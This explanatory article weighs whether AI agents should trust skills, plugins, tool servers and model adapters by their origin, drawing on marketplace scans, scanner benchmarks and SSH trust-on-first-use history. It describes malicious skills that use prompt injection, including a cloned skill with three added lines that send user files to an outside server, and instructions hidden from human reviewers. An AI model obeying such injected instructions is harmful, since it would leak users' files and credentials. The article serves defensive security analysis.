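# Should AI agents trust skills, tools and model adapters by their origin?

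## What does it mean to trust a plugin, skill or model adapter by its origin?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal over many steps, reading files, running commands and calling outside services. Users extend agents by loading components, which third parties make and publish. A component might enable an agent to fill in forms or connect it to a company's calendar. Users mostly don't know the people who made the components they install. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises users to install skills (one kind of component) only from "trusted sources", and to audit anything from elsewhere before using it.

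The origin of a plugin, skill or model adapter is who published it, from which account or address, and how it was built. Trusting it by origin means deciding what it may do based on those facts, before anyone has examined it.

### Four kinds of component

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, Anthropic's engineers describe an early skill for working with PDF documents. Its main file, SKILL.md, holds the core instructions. It has two more text files, reference.md and forms.md, and the second explains how to fill in forms. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts every form field from a PDF.

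The agent loads this folder in stages. At startup, it copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. When a user asks the agent to fill in a form, it judges from the description that the PDF skill is relevant and reads SKILL.md in full, then forms.md. It can run the Python script without reading it.

Each stage gives the skill's author some influence. The description is in the model's context in every session, even if the user never opens a PDF. The agent follows the text files as directions, and the script runs as a program on the user's machine. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill gives it "the standing to direct the agent" but no privilege that the session lacked before. A hostile author would not have to break into anything, because the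 skill works through the access the agent already has, which may include a command line, the user's files, the network and stored passwords. Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate powers and someone else steers it into misusing them.

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. A language model inferred these capabilities from the contents of each skill's folder, so the figures describe what a skill could do. When the researchers ran the skills in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), they saw only about one in twelve use a shell. They treat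 that figure as a lower bound because a single test session covers few of the ways a skill can run.

The file format does little to narrow this. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description. One optional field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the author wants pre-approved. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves all the others callable. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 readable listings declared anything in this field, and 457 of the 770 understated what their folder could do. The format has no field for a signature, and the specification's example puts the author's name in a free-form metadata field, where anyone can type any name.

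A plugin is a package that can bundle several such things. Anthropic's plugin directory includes a single skill for interface design, a library of programming skills, and a connector to an outside documentation service. A plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, can also add code that the agent program itself loads, so its author can do everything a skill author can and also run code inside the program. According to its ClawHub listing, installing *RADAAR*, a plugin for managing social media accounts, adds 94 tools for tasks from scheduling posts to sending inbox messages. All of them forward the agent's requests to the publisher's own server. The user supplies an API key, a secret string that identifies the account.

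That server is an example of the third kind of component, a tool server, which offers an agent callable functions, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. Some tool servers are packages that run on the user's machine. Others run on the operator's machines, and the agent reaches them over the internet. The operator of a remote server receives whatever the agent sends, which would include the documents if the PDF skill were a remote tool server. The operator also controls what the server returns and can change its code at any time without the user installing anything new.

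Fine-tunes and adapters change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further, and an adapter is a small file of weight changes that the user loads on top of a base model. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fine-tuning, which writes know-how into the weights, with skills, which keep it outside the model, where people can revise it without retraining. The difference also matters for trust, because a user can open forms.md and read it, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. The author of a fine-tune also influences how the agent interprets everything else it loads, including skills from other people.

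### How components reach an agent

Most users find components through a registry, a service that lists them. Some registries also host the files. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, hosts skills and plugins, and anyone with a sufficiently old account on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can upload them, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Each release creates a version record that nobody can later change, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Hosting lets the operator check files and remove bad ones, but attackers have still run malicious campaigns on ClawHub.

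Other registries only link to files stored elsewhere. On skills.sh, which the web company Vercel runs, the install command names an owner and a repository, and the files come from that repository. SkillsDirectory also links to outside repositories, but moderates submissions. A link guarantees less than a file, because whoever controls the address controls what the next user receives. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to download every skill that the main registries listed in early 2026. They found that 21,800 of the listed skills no longer existed in the named repositories, and that an outsider could have taken over seven abandoned repositories.

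The registries are growing so fast that counts soon go out of date. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 68,096 listings on ClawHub in July 2026, about twice its figure for March. The front page of skills.sh, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, showed more than 1.5 million skills in September, compared with the 86,800 that Holzbauer and colleagues recorded in March. SkillsMP, an index of skill files on GitHub, was a similar size when it was copied for *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) in June. The official MCP Registry is the nearest thing to a central list of tool servers, and AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* tallies its entries.

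| Registry | Where the files are | Newest count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | On the registry itself | 68,096 skills (14 July 2026) | Xiong and Zhang |
| skills.sh | Outside repositories | 1,522,971 skills (23 September 2026) | Vercel |
| SkillsDirectory | Outside repositories | 36,109 skills (9 March 2026) | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Public GitHub repositories | 1,640,440 skills (6 June 2026) | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
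| MCP Registry | Outside packages and servers | 78,140 tool servers (5 December 2026) | AgentMarketIndex |

These numbers count listings, and many listings are copies. Quasa's *Agent Skills Reached 3.8 Million Files—and Half Were Exact Copies* (2026) reports on GitSkills, a dataset that Giuseppe Destefanis and three co-authors collected from GitHub in July. It contains 3.8 million SKILL.md files but only about 1.9 million distinct texts. The two largest aggregators, which republish other people's skills in bulk, accounted for 21% of the 56,245 skills examined in *@skills* (2026). The same study also found official collections from companies such as Amazon Web Services (138 skills) and Google (92). So the account that publishes a skill may belong to the company whose product the skill is about, or to someone who copied the folder from a third person. Trusting the publisher is therefore different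 from trusting the author, and a listing may name only the publisher.

No one controls the skill format closely enough to decide for everyone what trusting a skill by its origin means. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On October 22, 2026, it gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) lists the name and logo, the GitHub organization and the agentskills.io domain as the assets transferred. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still on a proposed roadmap.

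### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Checking an origin relies mostly on three pieces of cryptography. One is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single character in forms.md would give a completely different result. It was designed to make finding a second file with the same fingerprint infeasible. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention led by the internet company Cloudflare, in which a publisher puts an index of skills on its own website with a SHA-256 value for each. An agent can then compare the file it downloads with the value in the index. An intruder who controlled the website could replace both the file and the value, so an agent can trust a hash only as much as it trusts the source of that hash.

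A digital signature ties a file to a key. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The publisher's software computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes, but the check doesn't identify the holder.

With a certificate, the user doesn't need to know the publisher's key in advance. A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a company or a web domain. The user has to rely on the third party to have checked the name properly.

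### What "trusted source" runs together

Suppose a user finds the PDF skill in a registry under Anthropic's name. To decide whether it comes from a trusted source, the user has to answer four questions, each needing different evidence.

1. Is this the named publisher?
2. Is the file unchanged since the publisher released it?
3. Is the publisher well-meaning and competent?
4. Is the component safe for this task?

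Evidence of origin bears directly on the first two questions. A certificate and a valid signature can show that Anthropic published the folder, as can a download from an account the company is known to control. A matching hash can show that nobody has altered the folder since, but it covers only the files inside. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on other software, 2,830 referred to at least one piece without fixing its version. A skill like that can fetch different code next month even if its own files haven't changed.

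The third question takes an inference from the publisher's identity to the publisher's character and skill. How far the inference carries depends on whether unsafe publishers would find the same evidence hard to produce. In Bayesian terms, where E is the evidence of origin:

odds(safe given E) = odds(safe) × P(E given safe) / P(E given unsafe)

A hostile author can create a key and sign a skill as easily as an honest author can. For a signature from an unknown key, the fraction is therefore close to one, and the odds barely change. A signature from a publisher with years of good releases and a business to lose is stronger evidence, because few hostile authors could obtain it. Its strength comes from what people know about the publisher, and the signature only connects that knowledge to the file. Pandey and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own origin checks. They confirmed that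 the packages, repositories and accounts a skill named existed, but they warn that a lookalike package registered by an attacker would pass.

A publisher's good character does not settle the fourth question either. In the same sample, 1,306 listings had high or critical exposure, meaning that misuse or error could do serious damage, but showed no sign of malice. Only 315 listings at those levels looked malicious or suspicious. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen listings labeled benign in full and found no missed threat. Most of the skills in these marketplaces that could do serious damage thus apparently come from publishers who meant no harm. Safety also depends on the session. The same PDF skill from the same publisher poses little risk to an agent that sees one blank form, and much more to an agent with access to a company's payroll.

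### Default trust

Default trust is the set of permissions an agent gives a component before it has any evidence except the component's origin. Badhe and colleagues offer notation that helps to pin this down. In their model a skill s may activate only if

T(s) ⊆ T(permitted),

where T(s) is the set of tools the skill declares and T(permitted) is the set that the current session allows. Default trust is what goes into T(permitted) when the agent knows only where the skill came from. It could be nothing at all, or read access to one folder, or everything the user can do.

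Current practice for skills is near the generous end. Pandey and colleagues describe new arrivals as "trusted by default" because installing a skill means copying a folder, and the user approves nothing beyond the copy. The agent program may still ask for confirmation before certain actions, but it shows the same prompts whether the folder came from Google or from a month-old account. Anthropic does take origin into account, advising users to audit skills from less trusted sources. But users must decide which sources those are, and a skill they accept as trusted gets the full powers of the session. A containment rule like the one above would limit the damage only if the agent enforced it while the skill ran, because so few authors declare their tools accurately.

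Any default that varies with origin needs a way to establish origin, and older software offers three. One is trust on first use, where an agent accepts the first key or file it sees from a publisher and objects only if a later one differs. This needs no outside body, but it offers no protection if the first contact was with an impostor.

Under a central authority, everyone's software accepts the approval of one body, such as a certificate authority or an app store. That body checks once for all users, so any mistake it makes affects all of them.

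In a web of trust, participants vouch for one another, and each user uses those endorsements to decide whom to trust. There is no central authority whose failure would affect everyone, but each user has to judge how much to rely on one stranger's endorsement of another.

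## Why judge a component by where it came from instead of by what it contains?

The argument for giving weight to a component's origin rests on three claims: inspection cannot settle whether a component is safe, malicious components come mostly from a small number of publishers, and checking origin takes little effort. If all three are true, an agent that ignores origin discards easily obtained evidence on a question it has no sure way to answer. The argument does not show that origin should decide whether the agent trusts a component.

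### Thompson's compiler

The best-known argument against relying on inspection comes from Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which describes how to put a back door into a program whose source code shows no trace of it.

The trick depends on the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a binary the machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the current version to build the next one. This lets information pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a special character whose number is 11. A programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source, builds a new compiler, and then deletes the number from the source. The new binary still contains the number and will copy it into every later compiler.

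Thompson then altered the compiler so that it recognized the source of "login", the Unix program that checks passwords, and produced a binary that also accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both alterations into the new compiler. (Thompson had already shown that a program can reproduce its own text, which is how the alterations could copy themselves.) He built this compiler once, installed it and restored the original source. From then on, the clean compiler source produced a tampered compiler, which put a back door in login even though login's source was clean too. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, got Thompson's code working again on a simulated machine of the period.

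Inspecting the binary may not help either. In the version of the story in Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the victims disassembled the binaries and found nothing, because the compiler had tampered with the tool they used. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In his subtitle, he suggests an alternative: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

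David A. Wheeler later developed a defense, which he described in his 2009 dissertation on "trusting trust". A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the suspect binary corresponds to its source. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, but the same attacker must not have tampered with it in the same way, so the defense still depends on a judgment about where that compiler came from.

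Thompson showed that clean source does not guarantee a clean program when an untrusted tool, such as a compiler, turns one into the other. This is a narrower conclusion than the moral he drew. No such tool comes between the written part of a skill and the agent, which reads the same SKILL.md that a person can open. The closest counterpart to the compiler is the model that interprets the text, and cryptographers have shown that a trainer could give some models a back door that no practical test would find. For ordinary skills, the case against relying on inspection has to rest on how well people inspect them in practice.

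### What scanners find in skills

Registries and security companies run automated scanners over skills, and their results vary widely. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's own scanner flagged 41.9% of the skills it checked, while a scanner from the company Socket flagged 3.8% on skills.sh. Differences between the two marketplaces explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it, because the gap was smaller when the researchers ran the same scanner on both. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of ClawHub skills and 14.0% of skills.sh skills, and one the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%.

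Five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 (0.12%) by all five.

The researchers then asked whether the flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of the projects they came from. They took skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 tool had rated as serious risks, sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a GitHub repository, and could download 2,887 of them. A language model compared each skill with the repository's description and code. For example, a skill that handles passwords looks alarming alone but ordinary inside a password manager's repository. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

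It is easy to read too much into that figure. The check left out ClawHub, where attackers had run known campaigns, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare with. The model was given at most three code files per repository, and only 100 lines of each, so an attacker could have put harmful code elsewhere. Two researchers also checked 20 repositories by hand. Two had disappeared and the other 18 looked benign, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with as many as 15% of repositories being bad.

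The result also supports judging by origin less than it appears to. The check combined the repository's contents with facts about the project, such as its age, activity and popularity. Suspicious cases scored almost the same as the whole set on those facts, averaging 41.1 out of 100 against 42.9. The scores for content differed more, at 51.5 against 65.2. Knowing where the skill came from helped mainly because it gave the model more to read.

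Benchmarks with known answers show how much the scanners miss. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones. The configurations caught between 8.7% and 98.4% of the malicious skills. The one that caught the most, from the software company Sentry, also flagged 937 of the benign skills.

The researchers had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and checked in a sandbox that each attack worked. On the 703 skills that real attackers had published, the ranking of the scanners changed completely. The detection rate of VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files past many antivirus engines, rose from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of the real attacks followed one pattern, delivering a kind of malware that antivirus engines recognize well. A scanner's score is therefore a poor guide to how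 it will perform on attacks unlike those in the test.

Some of the misses look hard to fix. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that examines a skill's text and code without running it. The scanner caught none of the 11 test skills that destroyed a user's files with ordinary commands, and 5 of the 12 that relied on prompt injection (text written to make a model act against its user). The samples are tiny, but the reason for the misses is general. A command that deletes a folder looks the same in a cleanup script as in sabotage, and the difference is whether the user's task called for it.

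Careful reading still catches a lot. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a collection in which most malicious skills contained no malicious code. Their authors had written the harmful step as a plain instruction, usually in full view, though often worded to seem routine. In 1.4% of the malicious skills, the authors had put the harmful instruction where an agent would see it but a person viewing the file normally would not. Inspection therefore produces evidence about skills, sometimes strong evidence, but rarely enough for an agent to act on without knowing anything else.

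### How common malicious skills are, and who publishes them

Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ about a hundredfold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, started from 98,380 skills in two indexes of GitHub projects. Pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates, which the researchers ran in a sandbox baited with fake passwords. Two researchers reviewed the 762 cases in which something suspicious happened and confirmed 157 as malicious.

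Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. It also found at least one critical flaw in 13.4% of the skills, but that figure includes honest mistakes such as an exposed password.

| Source | Skills examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) | Malicious behavior in a sandbox, confirmed by two reviewers |
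| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | 76 (1.9%) | Malicious content, confirmed by human review |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | 534 (13.4%) | Any critical flaw, deliberate or not |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 that people submitted, October 2026 | 6,637 (18.5%) | VirusTotal's own classification |

VirusTotal's share is a poor guide to the marketplaces, because people who submit a file to a malware service may already suspect it. The gap between 0.16% and 1.9% is more informative, and probably reflects differences in how the skills were published and counted. The two GitHub indexes collected any skill files developers had made public, many of which presumably were never meant for strangers. Anyone could upload directly to ClawHub, and Snyk scanned it during the ClawHavoc campaign, when attackers were uploading malicious skills in large numbers. *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal,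 2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days that month. Snyk also counted a malicious skill again each time it was reposted under another name.

The standard of proof differed too. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved within a 60-second session. They later rechecked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would mean about 80 more in the full set. Another 93.2% contained code whose trigger had never fired. If all of that code were hostile, the overall rate would be about 4%. Probably not all of it was, but 0.16% is clearly a minimum.

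The studies agree more closely that a few accounts publish many of the malicious skills. One actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and Snyk traced more than 40 skills to a single account. Guo and colleagues collected 703 skills from real attacks. Fifty accounts published all of them, and two of those accounts published 569 (81%). The 81% figure probably overstates the concentration, because the researchers started from publicly reported skills and then looked for others by the same accounts. The other two studies scanned whole collections, so this bias affects them less. Without the most prolific actor's skills, the rate of malicious skills in the GitHub indexes would fall by more than half, to 0.07%.

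This is good evidence for distrusting everything from an account once someone has caught it publishing malware, but much weaker evidence for trusting any other account. Until the first discovery, the worst account on ClawHub looked like any other unknown account. Accounts are also easy to create. According to Snyk, publishing there required a text file and a week-old GitHub account, and attackers were already reposting skills under new names. Attackers who published dozens of skills from one account had little reason to spread them out. If agents began judging skills by account, attackers would have a reason to do so, and the concentration would probably fall.

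Origin is easy to check if the agent only wants to verify a signature or look up an account, which takes a fraction of a second. But a quick inspection is easy too. The repository comparison cost Holzbauer and colleagues about one cent per skill. Reaching a firm conclusion takes much more work. Liu and colleagues' pipeline needed about 72 hours on a large server, plus two people to review 762 skills. Finding out whether a publisher deserves trust can be just as laborious. It is easy for an agent only when someone else has already done the work and the publisher has a record to look up.

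### What the same warning means from different sources

Bayes' rule shows how to combine origin and inspection. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of malicious skills and 40% of benign ones, regardless of who published them. A flag then multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. If 2% of a source's skills are malicious, the odds before scanning are 2 to 98. A flag raises them to 4.5 to 98, a probability of 4.4%. A scan without a flag multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.60, or one sixth.

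| Malicious share at the source | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| 12% | 23% | 2.2% |

A flagged skill's chance of being malicious can be one in 450 or almost one in four, depending on its source. An unflagged skill from the worst source is about ten times as likely to be malicious as a flagged skill from the best one, so an agent that looked only at the scanner's output would rank the two in the wrong order.

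The assumed error rates are realistic. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 92.7% of malicious skills and flagged 36.6% of benign ones, so its flag would multiply the odds that a skill is malicious by about 2.5. The assumed shares of malicious skills at each source are rougher. The first two are close to the rates from the GitHub indexes and from Snyk's scan, and the 12% is invented to represent something like brand-new accounts during an attack campaign. An agent would need rates for each kind of publisher, such as established companies and month-old accounts, but these studies measured whole marketplaces.

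A small firm's experience shows the low end of the table. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran a scanner from NVIDIA over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their firm used or might use. It produced 276 findings rated high or critical. They read every one, and none was malicious. The same scanner blocked 9 of 10 bad skills they had planted as a test, so it was working roughly as designed, but the firm's collection had almost nothing for it to find.

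Origin matters this much only because the scanner in the example is poor. VirusTotal flagged 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark but only 4 of the 4,000 benign ones, so its flag would multiply the odds that a skill is malicious by more than 200. Even at a source where one skill in a thousand is malicious, a flag would raise the risk to about 18%, and an agent should take it seriously whoever the publisher is. The true risk is probably lower, because the benign skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. Still, a warning from a scanner that rarely flags benign skills can outweigh a good origin. The absence of a warning means very little when the scanner misses most malicious skills.

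The example also assumes error rates are the same for every source, which is doubtful. Careful attackers can test a skill against popular scanners before publishing it, and official plugins may do more things that look dangerous. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports that almost all of the 15 skills NVIDIA's scanner marked as do-not-install came from the official vendors.

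### Forged origins, honest mistakes and newcomers

Attackers can fake a component's origin, which is a good reason to ignore names that nobody has verified and, if anything, strengthens the case for verifying them. The actor behind the 85 skills put a different well-known brand on each one. Liu and colleagues also found a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, to which someone had added three lines that led the agent to send the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer who knew the original could easily have approved the copy, since 98.3% of the text was the same. Checking for the original publisher's signature, if there had been one, would have exposed it.

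Account theft is harder to answer. Whoever takes over a respected account inherits its reputation, and the more permissions agents give to respected accounts, the more those accounts are worth stealing. Holzbauer and colleagues found abandoned repositories that were open to takeover, and 121 listed skills came from them. Insiders are a similar problem, and Thompson warned especially against code from "companies that employ people like me." A long record of good releases is still evidence, but it can't reduce the risk below the chance that the publisher's account is in the wrong hands.

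Pandey and colleagues found that honest publishers also make components that could do serious damage. Some of the danger comes from carelessness. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and access keys that authors had left in published skills. In Snyk's scan, 17.7% of the ClawHub skills fetched material from third parties, so even a well-made skill from a reputable author could expose the agent to a stranger's hostile instructions. An agent therefore still needs to check a component's contents and limit what the component can do, whoever published it.

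Judging skills by origin puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and this objection matters most for how agents should use origin. Skills are so new that nobody has a long record of publishing them. Among the repositories with flagged skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined, 43.4% had no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and a random set of repositories looked much the same. Having no reputation is normal for an honest author. If 2% of unknown publishers' skills are malicious, an agent that refuses them all rejects 49 harmless skills for each malicious one.

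That is a strong argument against using origin to decide whether an agent may install a component, but a weaker one against using it to decide how much access the component gets. A newcomer hardly needs a reputation to offer a skill that can read one folder and has no network connection. If the skill also needs a command line and the user's passwords, it seems fair to ask for more evidence from a newcomer than from an established publisher.

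## How does trust on first use work, and where has it failed?

Under trust on first use, a newcomer needs no reputation, because the program checks only whether a key or file has changed since it first saw it. The best-known example is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers and programmers use to send code to sites such as GitHub. Tatu Ylonen (2019), a co-author of the SSH standard, explains in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* that SSH had to work without a central system for certifying the keys of ordinary servers, because there was none in 1995.

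### How SSH remembers a server

Each SSH server has a public and a private host key, and the private key stays on the server. When a user first connects, the server sends the public key and proves that it holds the private one. The user's program, the client, has no saved key to compare this one with, so it shows the key's fingerprint, a short hash, and asks whether to continue. The user should check the fingerprint with the server's administrator outside this connection. If the user types "yes", the client saves the public key with the server's name.

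On each later connection, the client compares the server's key with the saved one. If they match, the login goes ahead without a warning. If they differ, the client prints a warning in capital letters that someone could be intercepting the connection, and normally refuses to connect until the user deletes the saved key.

A match shows that whoever answered holds the same key as last time, but not who they are, so the scheme catches only some attacks.

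| Situation | What the client does |
|---|---|
| An attacker intercepts a connection after an honest first one | Warns at once |
| An attacker intercepts the first connection but misses a later one | Accepts the attacker's key, then warns when the real server answers |
| An attacker intercepts the first connection and every later one | Never warns |
| An attacker has stolen the server's private key | Never warns |
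| The user connects to a lookalike name | Treats it as a new server and never warns |

An attacker must intercept all of a user's connections to stay hidden, because any mixture of intercepted and honest connections produces a warning. This is hard to sustain. If the attacker has a 90% chance of catching each connection, the chance of catching 20 in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%. That figure assumes that the misses are random, and an attacker who controls the user's only route to the server may never miss. The protection also depends on repeated contact, so a program that downloads a component once and never returns doesn't get it.

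An attacker needs much less effort to use a lookalike name. In *Why Key Fingerprints are Important*, Spinellis describes mistyping the address of a server at SourceForge, a code-hosting site, and accepting the key of whatever machine answered, which then asked for a password.

### The case for accepting the first key

Walfield and Koch (2016) argued in *TOFU for OpenPGP* for using trust on first use in signed and encrypted email. OpenPGP, a standard for such email, relied on a web of trust. Few users took the time to check one another's keys, and even careful ones could seldom authenticate anyone beyond friends of friends, so most people had no protection against forged keys most of the time. Trust on first use would give them some protection, with almost no work and no outside authority. Walfield and Koch wanted to stop mass surveillance and opportunistic attacks, and they accepted that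 a persistent attacker who targeted one person could still succeed.

Their software, unlike SSH, accepts a new key without asking. People often write to new correspondents, and attacks are rare, so a question at every first contact would train users to click "yes" even on the one warning that mattered. The software gives the new key only marginal trust at first, and full trust only after the user confirms it.

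Email is also open to impersonation in a way that SSH mostly is not, because the sender of an email chooses the name on the key, whereas an SSH user types the server's name. An attacker can make a new key under a name that looks right, and no warning appears because the new key conflicts with no stored key. Walfield and Koch suggest showing how many messages the user has received under each key, so that a supposed old friend with a count of zero stands out. Component registries have a similar problem because the publisher writes the name that users see. The attacker who put a different well-known brand on each of 85 malicious skills relied on this.

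Walfield and Koch argue that their scheme is stronger in practice than the web of trust, but they did not measure this. They present the advantage as a hypothesis in their introduction and as a fact in their conclusion, without having run a user study. Their argument is still plausible, since a weak check that runs for everyone can stop more attacks than a strong one that hardly anyone performs.

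### Do people check keys?

Andrew Ayer (2020) argues in *Short Take* that trust on first use works badly even for SSH. When a server's key changes, users see a frightening message and have no way to tell a legitimate change from an attack. Ayer quotes an email telling students who had seen the warning to delete the saved key and try again. If everyone does this, the connection is still encrypted, but nobody knows who is at the other end. The server's operator would know whether the change was legitimate but never sees the warning, so Ayer prefers public certificate logs that operators can monitor.

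There is little direct evidence of whether most users verify SSH keys. *A Large-Scale Analysis of SSHFP records* (2022) notes how little research there is on the first connection to an SSH server. The figure people usually cite comes from Gutmann's *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011). Gutmann planned to test whether users would notice a forged fingerprint that resembled the real one. To get a baseline, he asked support staff at two large organizations with several thousand computer-literate users how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not remember a single case or find a record of one. Gutmann dropped the experiment because the result "couldn't be worse than zero".

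This count leaves out anyone who asked a colleague or looked up the fingerprint on a web page. It also depends on support staff's memory. Ylonen, who has worked with dozens of large enterprises, also has the impression that users don't check fingerprints, but this too is based on experience rather than measurement.

In the nearest controlled test, *When Signal hits the Fan* (2018), 28 computer science students faced a simulated interception on the messaging app Signal, and 21 of them failed to verify the other person's key. The sample is small and Signal is not SSH, but most people would probably do no better than these students.

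Clearing the warning can even be reasonable for an individual user. Ylonen estimates that an organization with 100,000 servers easily reinstalls 2,000 of them a day, usually with new keys. If each reinstallation caused one warning and an attacker intercepted one connection a day, an extraordinarily high rate, only one warning in 2,001 would indicate an attack. A user who cleared every warning would be right 99.95% of the time, but the scheme would stop no attacks.

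The harm from careless acceptance may be limited. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer consider stealing a password this way impractical in most real settings, because the attacker has to be on the network path during the first connection, the user has to skip the check, and the server has to accept passwords.

### When a key has to change

In March 2023 GitHub discovered that its private RSA host key had briefly appeared in a public repository. GitHub had no reason to believe anyone had misused the key, but replaced it on March 24. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) included the warning that RSA users would now see and instructions to delete the old key. Users of GitHub's two other key types saw no warning.

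Some people did ask about the change, including one on a mailing list for Perl developers who wanted to know whether GitHub had really changed its key or whether this was an attack. Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's announcement. Automated systems could not ask anyone. In the exchange in Johnson (2023), *Re: GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, on a list for users of laboratory control software, one participant had received more than 100 emails about failed jobs.

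The warnings also went to the wrong people. Users who reached the real GitHub saw one because its key had changed. If a thief with the leaked key had intercepted a connection, the user would have seen no warning, because the client still had the old key on file. mjg59 (2023) points out in *Making SSH host certificates more usable* that the client detects the problem only if it reaches the legitimate server first.

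To replace the key safely, users needed another way to verify the new one. GitHub published the new fingerprint on its website and offered a command that downloaded its current keys from there. Web browsers and download tools verify that site through certificate authorities, so the recovery depended on the kind of central authority that SSH does without.

According to *How to rotate OpenSSH keys* (2023), a server planning to change its key can offer the new one ahead of time, and clients that already trust the server will save it automatically. This works less well in an emergency, when the operator wants clients to stop accepting the old key immediately. To address this, mjg59 proposes that clients remember the key of whoever signs the server's keys. A server could then replace a leaked host key without alarming users, though a thief could still impersonate the server to clients that had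 not yet received notice that the old key was invalid.

Websites tried a stricter version called HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP). On a first visit, the site gave the browser a list of acceptable keys that was valid for a set period. During that period, the browser refused any connection to the site that did not use one of those keys.

This went wrong at Smashing Magazine, a site about web design. Biilmann writes in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* that the site's certificate was about to expire, so the staff installed a new one with a new key and added that key to the list. But browsers that had saved the old list, which was valid for a year, refused the connection and so never received the new list. The staff couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired. Most returning visitors could not open the site from October 21 to 25, 2016.

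Chrome's developers decided to drop HPKP the following year. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, gave several reasons, including the risk of making a site unusable. Site owners also found it hard to choose keys that would work in every browser. An attacker who had wrongly obtained a certificate for a site could pin their own key and lock out the real owner, although Palmer knew of no case. Removing the feature would affect few sites, since a count in August 2016 found it on only 375 of the top million. Firefox's developers followed, and Keeler (2019), in *intent to unship*, blamed the low adoption largely on HPKP being too dangerous to use.

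### When the first copy is the bad one

Trust on first use can also apply to files. When a developer first downloads a module (a package of code) for the programming language Go, Go's tools record its hash and reject any later download of the same version that doesn't match. Hockman (2019), in *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*, explains that if each developer's tools do this separately, a malicious server could send altered code to one developer, whose tools would record that code's hash as correct.

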